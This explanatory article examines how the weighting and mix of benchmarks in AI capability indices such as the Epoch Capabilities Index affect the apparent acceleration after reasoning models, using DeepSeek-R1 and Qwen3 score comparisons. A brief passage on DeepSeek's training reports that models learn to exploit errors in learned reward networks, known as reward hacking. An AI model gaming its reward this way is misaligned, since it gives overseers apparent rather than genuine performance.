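# How the mix of subjects in AI capability indices affects the jump seen with reasoning models

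## Capability indices and reasoning models

A capability index combines an AI model's results on several tests into a single score. Researchers and forecasters use these scores to compare models and track progress. Several indices rose faster after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These are language models trained through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Their largest early gains were in mathematics and programming, and most of the indices rely on tests of those subjects. The faster rise may therefore reflect a general acceleration in AI, or it may be due in large part to the choice of tests.

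### Benchmarks and saturation

The tests in an index are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K contains school-level arithmetic word problems. AIME is a competition for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

A benchmark separates models well only if its difficulty is close to their ability. In the records of Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K but only 1% of a mock AIME exam. Llama 3-8B, a far weaker model, also solved 1% of the mock exam. Scores on that exam were still low in the summer of 2024, with 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1-preview then reached 31% in September, and its successor o1 reached 73% in December. Much of that rise is surely new ability. But a model can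 improve a great deal and still fail nearly every question on a hard exam, so any progress in mathematics among the 2023 models hardly showed in these scores. The curve would therefore look somewhat abrupt even if the underlying ability had grown at a constant pace.

At the top of the scale, the problem is saturation, which occurs when the best models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) classifies a benchmark as saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models cluster well below that level, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model, such as a reasoning model, can end. It measures the clustering by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical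 error of that gap. Nearly half of the 60 text benchmarks studied were saturated, with older ones saturated more often. The exact count is uncertain because every variation tested in the number of top models or the assumed error moved more than half of the benchmarks to a different band of the paper's five-band scale, although their ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed.

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, OpenAI said that GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark no longer distinguished the leading models, and it used AIME instead. A trend line that flattens near a benchmark's ceiling is therefore not evidence that the underlying ability stopped growing or even slowed.

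### Two ways to build an index

Capability indices combine benchmarks because individual benchmarks saturate and because developers rarely test models from different years on the same tasks. A combined index also covers a broader range of abilities than any single test.

The simpler way to build an index is to take a weighted average with published weights. Each model takes every test, and its index score is the sum of its test scores, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The company Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index this way. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general tests. One of the coding benchmarks, FrontierCode 2.0, accounts for 15% of the whole index, so a model that gains 20 percentage points on it and nothing elsewhere gains 3 points on the index.

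Published weights make it fairly easy to work out an index's domain mix, meaning the shares that come from mathematics, coding, knowledge, language, vision and other subjects, but the category labels can mislead. In Terminal-Bench-Science, the largest test in the science quarter of Artificial Analysis's index, models carry out tasks in a computer terminal and automatic tests pass or fail the results, so it has much in common with a programming test. The index is mostly English text, and Artificial Analysis measures visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately.

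Weighted averages also have to be revised as their component tests become less useful. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer distinguished frontier models sufficiently. It also shifted the remaining weights towards tasks in which a model acts over many steps. Scores from different versions of an index are not comparable unless someone reruns the older models on the new tests.

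A stitched index avoids the requirement that every model take every test. It puts all the models on one scale by fitting their abilities and the difficulties of the benchmarks together. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rests on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different papers. The formula is

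score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here C is the model's ability and D the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope α reflects how widely the tasks within a benchmark differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to solving most within a narrow range of ability, so the slope is steep.

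Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, D = 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope α of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with ability C = 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both. On ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97, and σ(0.97) is about 0.72, so the model should score 72%. On WeirdML, the same calculation gives 0.37 and a score of 59%. A model with C = 140 should score about 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. A ten-point increase in ability therefore raises the expected score by 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML.

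The scores are known, and a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Models that were tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare those benchmarks. If a model scores well on one and badly on another, the second is probably harder, which also affects the estimates for models tested on only one of the two. Ho and colleagues used ordinary least squares to fit 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model.

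Adding the same amount to every C and D does not change the predictions, and neither does stretching the scale and shrinking the slopes to match. The scale is therefore arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit does not use release dates, so if ECI scores start to rise faster in some year, the change comes from the benchmark results and not from an assumption about the pace of progress.

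The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues concede that this is false but defend it as the simplest assumption to try. For example, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude models did better on software benchmarks, and worse on mathematics, than their general scores would predict. When a model's ability varies by subject like this, its single score is a compromise between subjects, and the balance depends on which benchmarks are included. Each benchmark's effective weight (how much it moves the index) comes from the fit and is not set by hand.

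Trend lines on either kind of index usually follow the frontier, the models with the highest score on a measure when they were released. Which models are on the frontier depends on the measure. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored 70% on AIME, far above any model the company had released before, but it scored 85.2% on MMLU, below the older GPT-4o's 88.7% (OpenAI, 2024). It advanced the frontier in competition mathematics but not in general knowledge.

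### How reasoning models learn

All of these systems first learn from a very large body of text and then go through reasoning training. OpenAI published o1's results but little of its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which also covers R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason without worked examples from people.

During training, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded each answer partly for a correct final result and partly for keeping to a prescribed format. The reasoning itself was not graded. The training procedure then subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided the difference by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and only correctness counts, scored as 1 or 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right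 answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

R1-Zero's training required marking about 5.3 million answers, over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. Marking on that scale is practical for verifiable tasks, whose answers a machine can check: a program can compare a calculation with the known solution or run code against tests. Essays and advice can't be checked this way, so the usual substitute is a second neural network that predicts which answer people would prefer. DeepSeek kept such networks out of its reasoning training because models in large-scale training learn to exploit the networks' errors, which is known as reward hacking. The finished model, R1, did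 receive rewards of this kind for general questions, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final stage, since longer training with them risked reward hacking. Mathematics and code could therefore receive far more of this training than writing could.

Reasoning models have mostly improved more in subjects with checkable answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its developers found it limited in writing and open-domain question answering. In OpenAI's blind comparisons, people preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some natural-language tasks. There were some gains beyond the checkable subjects. OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of MMLU's 57 subjects, and R1-Zero also did well on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Developers reported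 these results for their own models, and the results are better evidence of which subjects improved more than of how much more they improved.

The releases came within about four months. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. The full o1 followed in December, first in ChatGPT and then for developers. *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT* (Metz, 2024) reported the ChatGPT release on 5 December, and Epoch AI dates the developer version to the 17th. DeepSeek-R1 appeared on 20 January 2025, with weights that anyone could download. Release dates only roughly indicate when the ability existed, since OpenAI had already published o1's scores in September.

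The later changes in the indices may not be due to reinforcement learning alone, because it arrived together with longer outputs and more computation per answer. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose both with more training and with more time spent on each answer. On AIME, the same o1 model solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring function picked the best of 1,000. R1-Zero's training also suggests that length matters. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, and both answer length and accuracy jumped. Testing rules can add to the difference. Artificial Analysis caps ordinary models at 16,384 tokens (word fragments) of output but lets reasoning models produce as much as their developers allow. That may well be the fair way to test them, but a higher score then reflects a higher output limit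 as well as different training.

### A step or a faster pace

If an index rises unusually fast after September 2024, this could be a level shift, a one-off rise in the trend line after which the old rate may resume. It could also be a slope change, a lasting change in the rate itself, which is called acceleration when the rate increases. The breakpoint is the date at which a fitted trend changes slope. In the invented scores below, new models come out every half-year and the change falls between the third and fourth periods.

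| Half-year | No change | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| 3 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| 4 | 112 | 118 | 115 |
| 5 | 116 | 122 | 122 |
| 6 | 120 | 126 | 129 |

With the level shift, the index gains 6 extra points once and then goes back to gaining 4 per half-year. With the slope change, it gains 7 per half-year from then on. Both scores are 122 in period 5, a year after the third period, and they diverge after that. The two cases therefore imply quite different forecasts despite having the same total in period 5, because the lead over the old trend stays at 6 points with the level shift and keeps growing with the slope change.

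A statistical model that allows for a bend but not a step will also tend to show acceleration in data of this kind. A straight line from the third to the sixth score in the level-shift column rises 6 points per half-year, 50% faster than before, although the index grew at exactly the old rate in two of those three intervals.

Both patterns can also arise in one subject and affect an index that includes it. AI may therefore have sped up in general, or mainly in the subjects that the indices count most. If it sped up in general, scores on tests of knowledge, language and vision should have accelerated at about the same time as scores in mathematics and code, unless they were already close to the maximum. The common claim that progress in knowledge, language and vision was smoother has to be checked against data, and saturated tests could make that progress look smoother than it was.

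Epoch AI publishes versions of the ECI for mathematics and for software engineering, but its *Domain-specific ECI* page warns against comparing their slopes. The method scales every version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the versions can show a sudden jump in one subject but not a lasting difference in pace between subjects.

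## How the mix of tests sets the size of a jump

The same test results can produce a large jump in one index and a small one in another, because indices combine results in different ways. The examples in this section show how large the difference can be and are small enough to check by hand. Their scores are invented, except where a real model or benchmark is named. The examples assume that reasoning models gained more in mathematics than in general knowledge, but don't establish how much more.

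### Weighted averages

Suppose a new generation of models raises the best score on a mathematics test from 40% to 60%, and the best score on a knowledge test from 90% to 93%. An index that gives mathematics 75% of the weight and knowledge 25% rises by 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 3 = 15.75 points. With the weights swapped, it rises by 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 3 = 7.25 points. The first jump is more than twice the second, although the models gave the same answers. If both scores had risen by 10 points, the index would have risen by 10 points under any weights, so the mix affects the jump only to the extent that gains differ between subjects.

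Mathematics also accounts for a larger share of the jump than its weight in the index. At a weight of 75%, it supplies 15 of the 15.75 points, or 95%. At a weight of 25%, it supplies 69%. A benchmark's effective weight therefore depends on how much its scores change as well as on its assigned weight.

Statisticians know this problem from rankings of countries and universities. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace the term "effective weight" to work by Stanley and Wang in psychometrics, published in 1968. For a component x with stated weight w in an index y, the definition is

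effective weight = cov(wx, y) / var(y),

where the variance measures how widely the index differs between the things it ranks, and the covariance measures how closely the component follows it. The effective weights add up to 1, although a single one can be negative.

Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who rates staff by a plain average of their scores for publications, teaching and administration. If the publication scores have seven times the variance of the other two and the three are uncorrelated, publications get an effective weight of 78% and the others 11% each. Rescaling all three to the same variance removes that imbalance, but correlation can create another. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, they get 39% each and publications only 23%. An AI index can easily have both correlated scores and unequal variances. Scores on several mathematics and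 coding tests tend to rise together, and the best models may all be within a few points of each other on an older knowledge test.

Paruolo and colleagues examined six real indices, including the Human Development Index, and found that a component's stated importance was often very different from its measured importance. In most cases, the correlations between components meant that no set of non-negative weights could produce the stated importance. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) offers an algebraic method for making the contributions match any chosen weights, but it changes how the index is built, not just its weights. Readers who see a published weight of 25% therefore still have to work out how much of a given rise that component explains.

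### Scores near the ceiling

The knowledge score in the example rose only 3 points, from 90% to 93%, but this cut the error rate from 10% to 7%, or by almost a third. The error rate in mathematics fell by a third, from 60% to 40%. Measured by errors, the two subjects improved by similar proportions, even though the mathematics score rose 20 points.

The usual remedy is the logit transformation, which replaces a score p with the logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

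logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the logit, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. In the example, mathematics gains 0.81 and knowledge gains 0.39, so the mathematics gain is about 2 times the knowledge gain, compared with almost 7 times in raw points. The choice of weights also matters less. A 75% weight on mathematics gives a jump 1.4 times as large as a 25% weight does, compared with 2.2 times in raw points.

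The logit is the inverse of the S-shaped function σ in the ECI formula. If a benchmark follows that curve with slope α, dividing the gain in the logit of its score by α gives the gain in ability. A stitched index therefore makes this correction automatically, as long as the curve fits the benchmark.

Near the ceiling, small errors in the test can greatly distort the result. Suppose that 5% of the knowledge questions have wrong answer keys, so that the highest attainable score is 95%. The odds then become p / (0.95 − p), and the gain from 90% to 93% is 0.95 on the logit scale, which is more than the gain in mathematics. Chance can also distort the result. On a test of 100 questions, one more right answer raises a model's score from 98% to 99% and adds 0.70, about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. Guessing inflates low scores. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers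 evaluate AI, the ECI uses scores rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero, which turns 40% on a four-option test into 20%.

When scores are above about 95%, a logit curve is not much better evidence about the pace of progress than the raw percentages are.

### Effective weights in a stitched index

The effective weights in a stitched index can be derived from the fit. The simplest case is one in which the slopes and difficulties of the benchmarks are fixed and only a model's ability C has to be found. Epoch AI does this for its mathematics and software versions of the ECI, apart from a small extra term that keeps the fit stable. Least squares picks the C that minimises

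Σ (σ(α(C − D)) − s)²,

where s is the model's actual score on a benchmark and the sum runs over all the benchmarks it took. Write p for the expected score. If C rises by one small unit, p rises by k = αp(1 − p), which is the steepness of the curve at that point. At the best C, the errors multiplied by their k values add up to zero. If the actual scores now change by small amounts Δs, and the curves fitted well to begin with, the estimate changes by

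ΔC = Σ kΔs / Σ k².

Let δ be the ability gain that one benchmark would imply if it were the only one. Its score then changes by about kδ, and substituting this for Δs gives

ΔC = Σ k²δ / Σ k².

The index gain is therefore a weighted average of the gains on the separate benchmarks, with each benchmark's effective weight proportional to k², or (αp(1 − p))². The steepness k is squared because it has two effects. A given gain in ability moves the score further where the curve is steep, and least squares adjusts C mainly to fit the benchmarks whose expected scores change most with C.

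Suppose a model scores 50% on a mathematics test and 90% on a knowledge test, and the two tests have equal slopes. Then p(1 − p) is 0.25 for mathematics and 0.09 for knowledge. The weights are proportional to the squares of these values, 0.0625 and 0.0081, so mathematics gets about 88% of the weight and knowledge about 12%. If ability rises by 10 in mathematics and by 2 in knowledge, the index rises by about 9.1, compared with 6 under equal weights.

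The approximation may be inaccurate for a gain as large as 10. With both slopes at 0.1, these gains take the mathematics score from 50% to 73% and the knowledge score from 90% to 92%. Solving the least-squares problem exactly gives a gain of 9.6, slightly more than the approximation, because the knowledge curve gets even flatter as the estimate of C rises.

A test's effective weight depends on both its slope and the model's score, so it differs from model to model within one index. ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally difficult but have slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. For a model that scores 50% on both, the formula gives ARC-AGI 87% of their combined weight. For a model at 160 on the ECI scale, with expected scores of 96% on ARC-AGI and 76% on WeirdML, ARC-AGI's share is only 28%.

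A test that is much too hard for a model has as little influence on the model's estimate as one that is much too easy. Epoch AI's data include a version of GPT-5 mini that scored 78% on the mock AIME exam and 19% on FrontierMath, which is much harder. If the two tests had equal slopes, the mock exam would get 55% of their combined weight and FrontierMath 45%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% on the mock exam, and o1 scored 73%. If the exam's slope stayed the same, its k² was about nine times as large for o1. The exam could therefore affect the estimate for o1 considerably, even though it hardly affected the estimates for most models of mid-2024.

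*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the same pattern by analyzing measurement error. Using Epoch AI's public code, it estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier determines a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within about 4. Because weight is proportional to the inverse square of the error, the benchmark would count roughly 28 times as much at 50% as at 95%. The post warns that its assumption of constant noise fails near the ends of the scale, where real scores vary less.

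Epoch AI's current Bayesian fit allows for this, so the squared formula no longer holds exactly. Epoch AI assumes that the scatter shrinks in proportion to √(p(1 − p)) and estimates a separate noise level σ_b for each benchmark. Dividing k² by the square of the scatter gives weights roughly proportional to α²p(1 − p)/σ_b², which still favour mid-range tests, but less strongly than the squared formula does. With equal slopes and noise levels, the mathematics test has about 74% of the weight and the knowledge test 26%, and the index gains just under 8 points instead of 9.1.

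The choice of curve also matters. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about equally well. With a straight line, a benchmark where models score 90% counts as much as one with the same slope where they score 50%. The data therefore give little basis for deciding how quickly a test should lose influence as models approach its ceiling.

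### Refitting and splitting

The general ECI estimates abilities, slopes and difficulties together, which can affect the jump in two ways that partly offset each other. If many new models gain more in mathematics than in knowledge, the fit can make the mathematics curves steeper. On a steeper curve, the same rise in score corresponds to a smaller rise in ability, which reduces the jump. But steeper curves also give the mathematics tests more weight in the common scale, which tends to increase the jump. There is no general rule for which effect is larger. The estimates for old models can also change, and Epoch AI notes that values may shift slightly even for models with no new results.

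When the mix of tests changes, the scale has to be fixed again, which can hide the effect of the change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the first reasoning models came out between the two. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 is at 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Stretching this scale to fit the two fixed points puts GPT-4 at 125. If a different mix of tests halved the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and left the earlier gain alone, GPT-5 would still be at 150, but GPT-4 would drop to 120. The chart would show faster progress before the reasoning models and the same 20-point gain afterwards, so the effect of the new mix would appear only in the ratio between the earlier and later rates.

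Splitting a benchmark can also change an index, even if no questions are added or removed. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty effectively doubles its weight. The sum of squared errors has one term per benchmark, however many questions the benchmark contains, so two halves with the same k contribute 2k² where the whole contributed k². In the example above, splitting the mathematics test raises its weight from 88% to 94% and the index gain from 9.1 to 9.5. Splitting the knowledge test instead lowers the gain to 8.4. In the Bayesian version, the weight may less than double, because shorter tests have noisier scores and the fit can give each half a higher noise level.

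Four of the 59 benchmarks listed in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* are from FrontierMath, whose easier and harder tiers each appear in an old and a corrected version. The tiers differ in difficulty, but the old and corrected versions surely overlap a good deal, so one kind of mathematics gets extra weight for a model with scores on both.

### A mix that changes over time

A change in the mix can also look like an acceleration, even when every subject keeps improving at its old pace. A chained index adds each year's growth, calculated with that year's weights, to the previous year's level. If such an index covers two subjects, one growing by 15 points a year and the other by 5, raising the weight of the faster subject from 20% to 80% increases the index's growth from 7 to 13 points a year.

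| Year | Weight of the faster subject | Index growth | Index at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 7 | 107 |
| 2 | 40% | 9 | 116 |
| 3 | 60% | 11 | 127 |
| 4 | 80% | 13 | 140 |

Growth almost doubles although neither subject sped up, and the index will keep growing by 13 points a year for as long as the new weights stay in place. Changing the weights in a chained index therefore changes its slope, whereas a one-off jump in mathematics under fixed weights shifts only the index's level.

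On a jointly fitted scale such as the ECI, which does not add up yearly growth rates, the effect of the mix disappears in the simplest case. Suppose all models follow the same path, so that whenever one model is 15 points better than another in the fast subject, it is 5 points better in the slow one. A single ability that grows at a constant rate can then explain every score, if the fit gives the fast subject's tests slopes three times as steep as the slow subject's. Which tests each model took does not matter, as long as enough models took tests in both subjects to link them.

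The mix of tests again affects the size of the jump when models leave the common path. If reasoning training raised mathematics scores relative to knowledge scores within a few months, no fixed set of slopes can describe both the older and the newer models, and a model's estimated ability depends on which tests it was scored on. Older models have more results on older tests. If newer models have mostly been tested on mathematics and coding, part of a measured acceleration comes from the change in coverage. Test-makers who design tests around the strengths of current models would add to this effect. Epoch AI's fit starts from the assumption that slopes do not differ too widely. Where few scores contradict that assumption, some of the difference in pace between subjects may end up in the ability estimates.

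We would need data to know how much of this happens in the real ECI, but the arithmetic does show that the joint fit partly protects against a drifting mix of tests. This protection is weakest when a new kind of model improves unevenly.

### Checking an index chart

The most useful check on a weighted average is to multiply each test's gain by its weight, which shows how much each test adds to the rise. If two or three tests account for most of it, the chart mainly shows progress on those tests. Recalculating the index with equal weights is another check, and it takes only minutes. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which rates how AI models affect people, equal weights changed parts of the ranking. Two models had close positive scores, and leaving out either of two benchmarks reversed their order. One of these models led on negative effects, and it kept that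 lead whichever single benchmark was left out.

When several tests cover the same subject, removing whole subjects is a better check than removing one test at a time. Suppose an index gives equal weight to four tests, three in mathematics that gained 20 points each and one in knowledge that gained 3. The index gains 15.75 points. It still gains 14.3 without one of the mathematics tests, but only 3 without all three. Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and found a median growth rate of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64, against 0.55 for the full set. This is good evidence that the average rate does not depend on a few benchmarks. It is weaker evidence on whether the mix of subjects contributes to a jump, because random removal tends to leave the balance between subjects as it was, and an average over the whole period can hide a change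 in the growth rate partway through.

A second index can help check the size of a jump if it uses different tests. When *Frontier Lag* replaced the ECI with Artificial Analysis's index, which was available for 55% of the papers it covered, the results for two of its main hypotheses kept the same sign. But a matching sign doesn't confirm the size of an acceleration, and two indices that both emphasize mathematics and code can agree only because they share that emphasis.

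It also helps to compare the dates on which tests entered or left the index with the date of the bend and, where the data allow, to redraw the trend with a fixed set of tests that models from before and after that date all took. If the bend disappears, the change of tests probably caused it, unless the fixed set is too easy or too hard to show progress. The reader can rule that out by checking that the best models' scores on those tests lie mostly between about 10% and 90%.

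Finally, the models should be tested under similar conditions. *Frontier Lag* notes that the ECI takes a model's best score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. A model with several such settings has more chances at a high score than an older model with only one. If longer reasoning helps most in mathematics, that advantage also depends on the mix of tests.

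## The same model with and without reasoning training

Comparing two closely related models is the most direct way to see which subjects gain from reasoning training. If both were built from the same base model and released within weeks of each other, a better base model cannot explain the difference in their scores. Such pairs don't show how fast AI improves over several years, but they provide measured gains in place of the invented ones in the earlier examples.

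### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented pair comes from DeepSeek, which released the ordinary model V3 on 26 December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and they have the same size and architecture. DeepSeek also trained R1 on some of V3's fine-tuning data for tasks other than reasoning.

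The rest of their training differs. V3 learned from example answers and then from conventional reinforcement learning. R1 began with a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. DeepSeek then combined the resulting model's best answers with data on other tasks for a second round of fine-tuning, and finished with reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later extended to cover R1, puts the combined data at about 800,000 samples and describes the second fine-tuning as a continuation of the earlier training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the second fine-tuning started again from the base model. If so, R1 learned much of its reasoning by imitating an earlier model's answers. R1 also writes far more before it answers, averaging 8,793 tokens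 of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 competition mathematics problems. Comparing the two models measures the combined effect of all these differences.

The table lists every test in DeepSeek's comparison that has definite answers, apart from the Codeforces contest ratings. Scores are percentages, and the last column gives the gain on the logit scale.

| Test | Subject | V3 | R1 | Points | Logits |
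|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | +40.6 | +1.81 |
| CNMO 2024 | Chinese mathematics olympiad | 43.2 | 78.8 | +35.6 | +1.59 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 90.2 | 97.3 | +7.1 | +1.36 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 36.2 | 65.9 | +29.7 | +1.23 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 42.0 | 49.2 | +7.2 | +0.29 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing | 49.6 | 53.3 | +3.7 | +0.15 |
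| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 | +12.4 | +0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge, harder | 75.9 | 84.0 | +8.1 | +0.51 |
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge, corrected | 89.1 | 92.9 | +3.8 | +0.47 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 88.5 | 90.8 | +2.3 | +0.25 |
| SimpleQA | Short questions on obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.1 | +5.2 | +0.26 |
| FRAMES | Questions on long documents | 73.3 | 82.5 | +9.2 | +0.54 |
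| DROP | Reading comprehension | 91.6 | 92.2 | +0.6 | +0.08 |
| IF-Eval | Following format instructions | 86.1 | 83.3 | −2.8 | −0.22 |
| C-Eval | General knowledge in Chinese | 86.5 | 91.8 | +5.3 | +0.56 |
| CLUEWSC | Chinese pronouns in context | 90.9 | 92.8 | +1.9 | +0.25 |
| C-SimpleQA | Short factual questions in Chinese | 68.0 | 63.7 | −4.3 | −0.19 |

MATH-500 scores rose by fewer raw points than MMLU-Pro scores but by more than two and a half times as much in logits, because V3 already solved 90% of the MATH-500 problems. Measured in logits, the gains on the three mathematics tests are fairly similar and clearly larger than those on the knowledge tests.

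Among the coding tests, R1 gained 1.23 logits on programming contests but only 0.29 and 0.15 on the two tests closer to everyday software work. DeepSeek attributes the smaller gains to having done little reinforcement learning on software tasks, because they take a long time to evaluate and so slow the training. An index with a quarter of its weight on "coding" could therefore show a large jump or hardly any, depending on which kind of coding it tests.

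An equal-weight average of all 17 tests rises by 9.7 points. Without the three mathematics tests and LiveCodeBench, it rises by 4.0 points. On the logit scale, removing the same four tests reduces the average gain from 0.56 to 0.27. These four tests account for roughly two-thirds of the jump on either scale.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the mathematics result. On the 2025 AIME, an exam published after R1's training, V3 solved 3.3 of 15 problems on average and R1 solved 11.3.

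DeepSeek's intermediate models help separate the effect of reasoning training from that of the other stages. R1-Zero, which received reinforcement learning alone, scored 1.7 points above the base model on MMLU, 4.5 above it on MMLU-Pro and 10.2 above it on SimpleQA, but 12 points below it on IF-Eval. It scored almost 39 points above V3 on AIME but 7 points below it on MMLU-Pro. Its answers were often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, which may have lowered some of its scores.

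R1's improvement on open-ended questions came mostly from later training rather than from reasoning training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model compares the answers, V3 scored 70.0%. An intermediate version of R1, taken just after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, scored 55.8%. The final stage, which included rewards for preferred answers, raised the score from 62.1% to 87.6%.

### Earlier evidence from prompting and o1

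The uneven pattern is older than reasoning models. Ordinary models could already write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, if the user added an instruction such as "think step by step". *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compiled 1,218 comparisons of answers with and without a chain of thought from 110 papers. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with it and 56.1% without.

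Sprague and colleagues' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave a similar result. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's answer. Scores on a test regarded as measuring general knowledge can therefore rise because models got better at its calculations. The written steps mainly helped models carry out a calculation, and models that passed the calculation to an external solver did better still. These results are for prompting, not reasoning training. The researchers suggested that models trained more heavily on chains of thought might extend the benefit to other subjects.

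OpenAI published its first o1 results in the same month. It did not state how much o1 has in common with GPT-4o, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between V3 and R1, but it broke the GPQA science scores down by subject. From GPT-4o to o1, physics rose from 59.5% to 92.8%, chemistry from 40.2% to 64.7% and biology from 61.6% to 69.2%. In logits, the gains are 2.17, 1.00 and 0.34. This order would be expected if calculation drove the gains, although the biology figure is uncertain. OpenAI's majority-vote scores for biology match 12, 13 and 14 right answers out of 19, so a single question moves the score by about 5 points.

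In OpenAI's blind comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o on difficult, open-ended prompts, the mathematics and coding results fit the same pattern. Raters did not prefer o1-preview on some natural-language tasks, but this is harder to interpret because their votes reflect style as well as ability, and o1-preview was an early version. R1's AlpacaEval scores suggest that further training on preferences can remove such a weakness in a reasoning model.

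### Reasoning switched on and off

Some later models let users turn the reasoning off, which makes it possible to test one set of weights in both modes. Alibaba's Qwen3 family, from April 2025, works this way. After reinforcement learning, Alibaba fine-tuned the models on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning, so that an instruction in the prompt selects the mode. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives these scores for the largest model, Qwen3-235B:

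| Test | Off | On | Points | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 24.7 | 81.5 | +56.8 | +2.60 |
| AIME 2024 in 55 languages | 32.4 | 80.8 | +48.4 | +2.17 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 37.7 | 80.3 | +42.6 | +1.91 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.3 | 70.7 | +35.4 | +1.49 |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.9 | 71.1 | +8.2 | +0.37 |
| MMLU-Redux | 89.2 | 92.7 | +3.5 | +0.43 |
| MMLU in 14 languages | 79.8 | 84.3 | +4.5 | +0.31 |
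| INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) | 75.6 | 78.7 | +3.1 | +0.18 |
| IFEval | 83.2 | 83.4 | +0.2 | +0.01 |

The multilingual tests show how a subject label can mislead. Turning reasoning on raises the average score on the six tests Alibaba groups under that label by 15.8 points. Two of the six are mathematics tests in many languages. The other four, which cover knowledge, logic and following instructions, rise by only 4.7 points on average. An index that counted all six as language tests would show a sharp jump in language ability, but most of it would come from the two mathematics tests.

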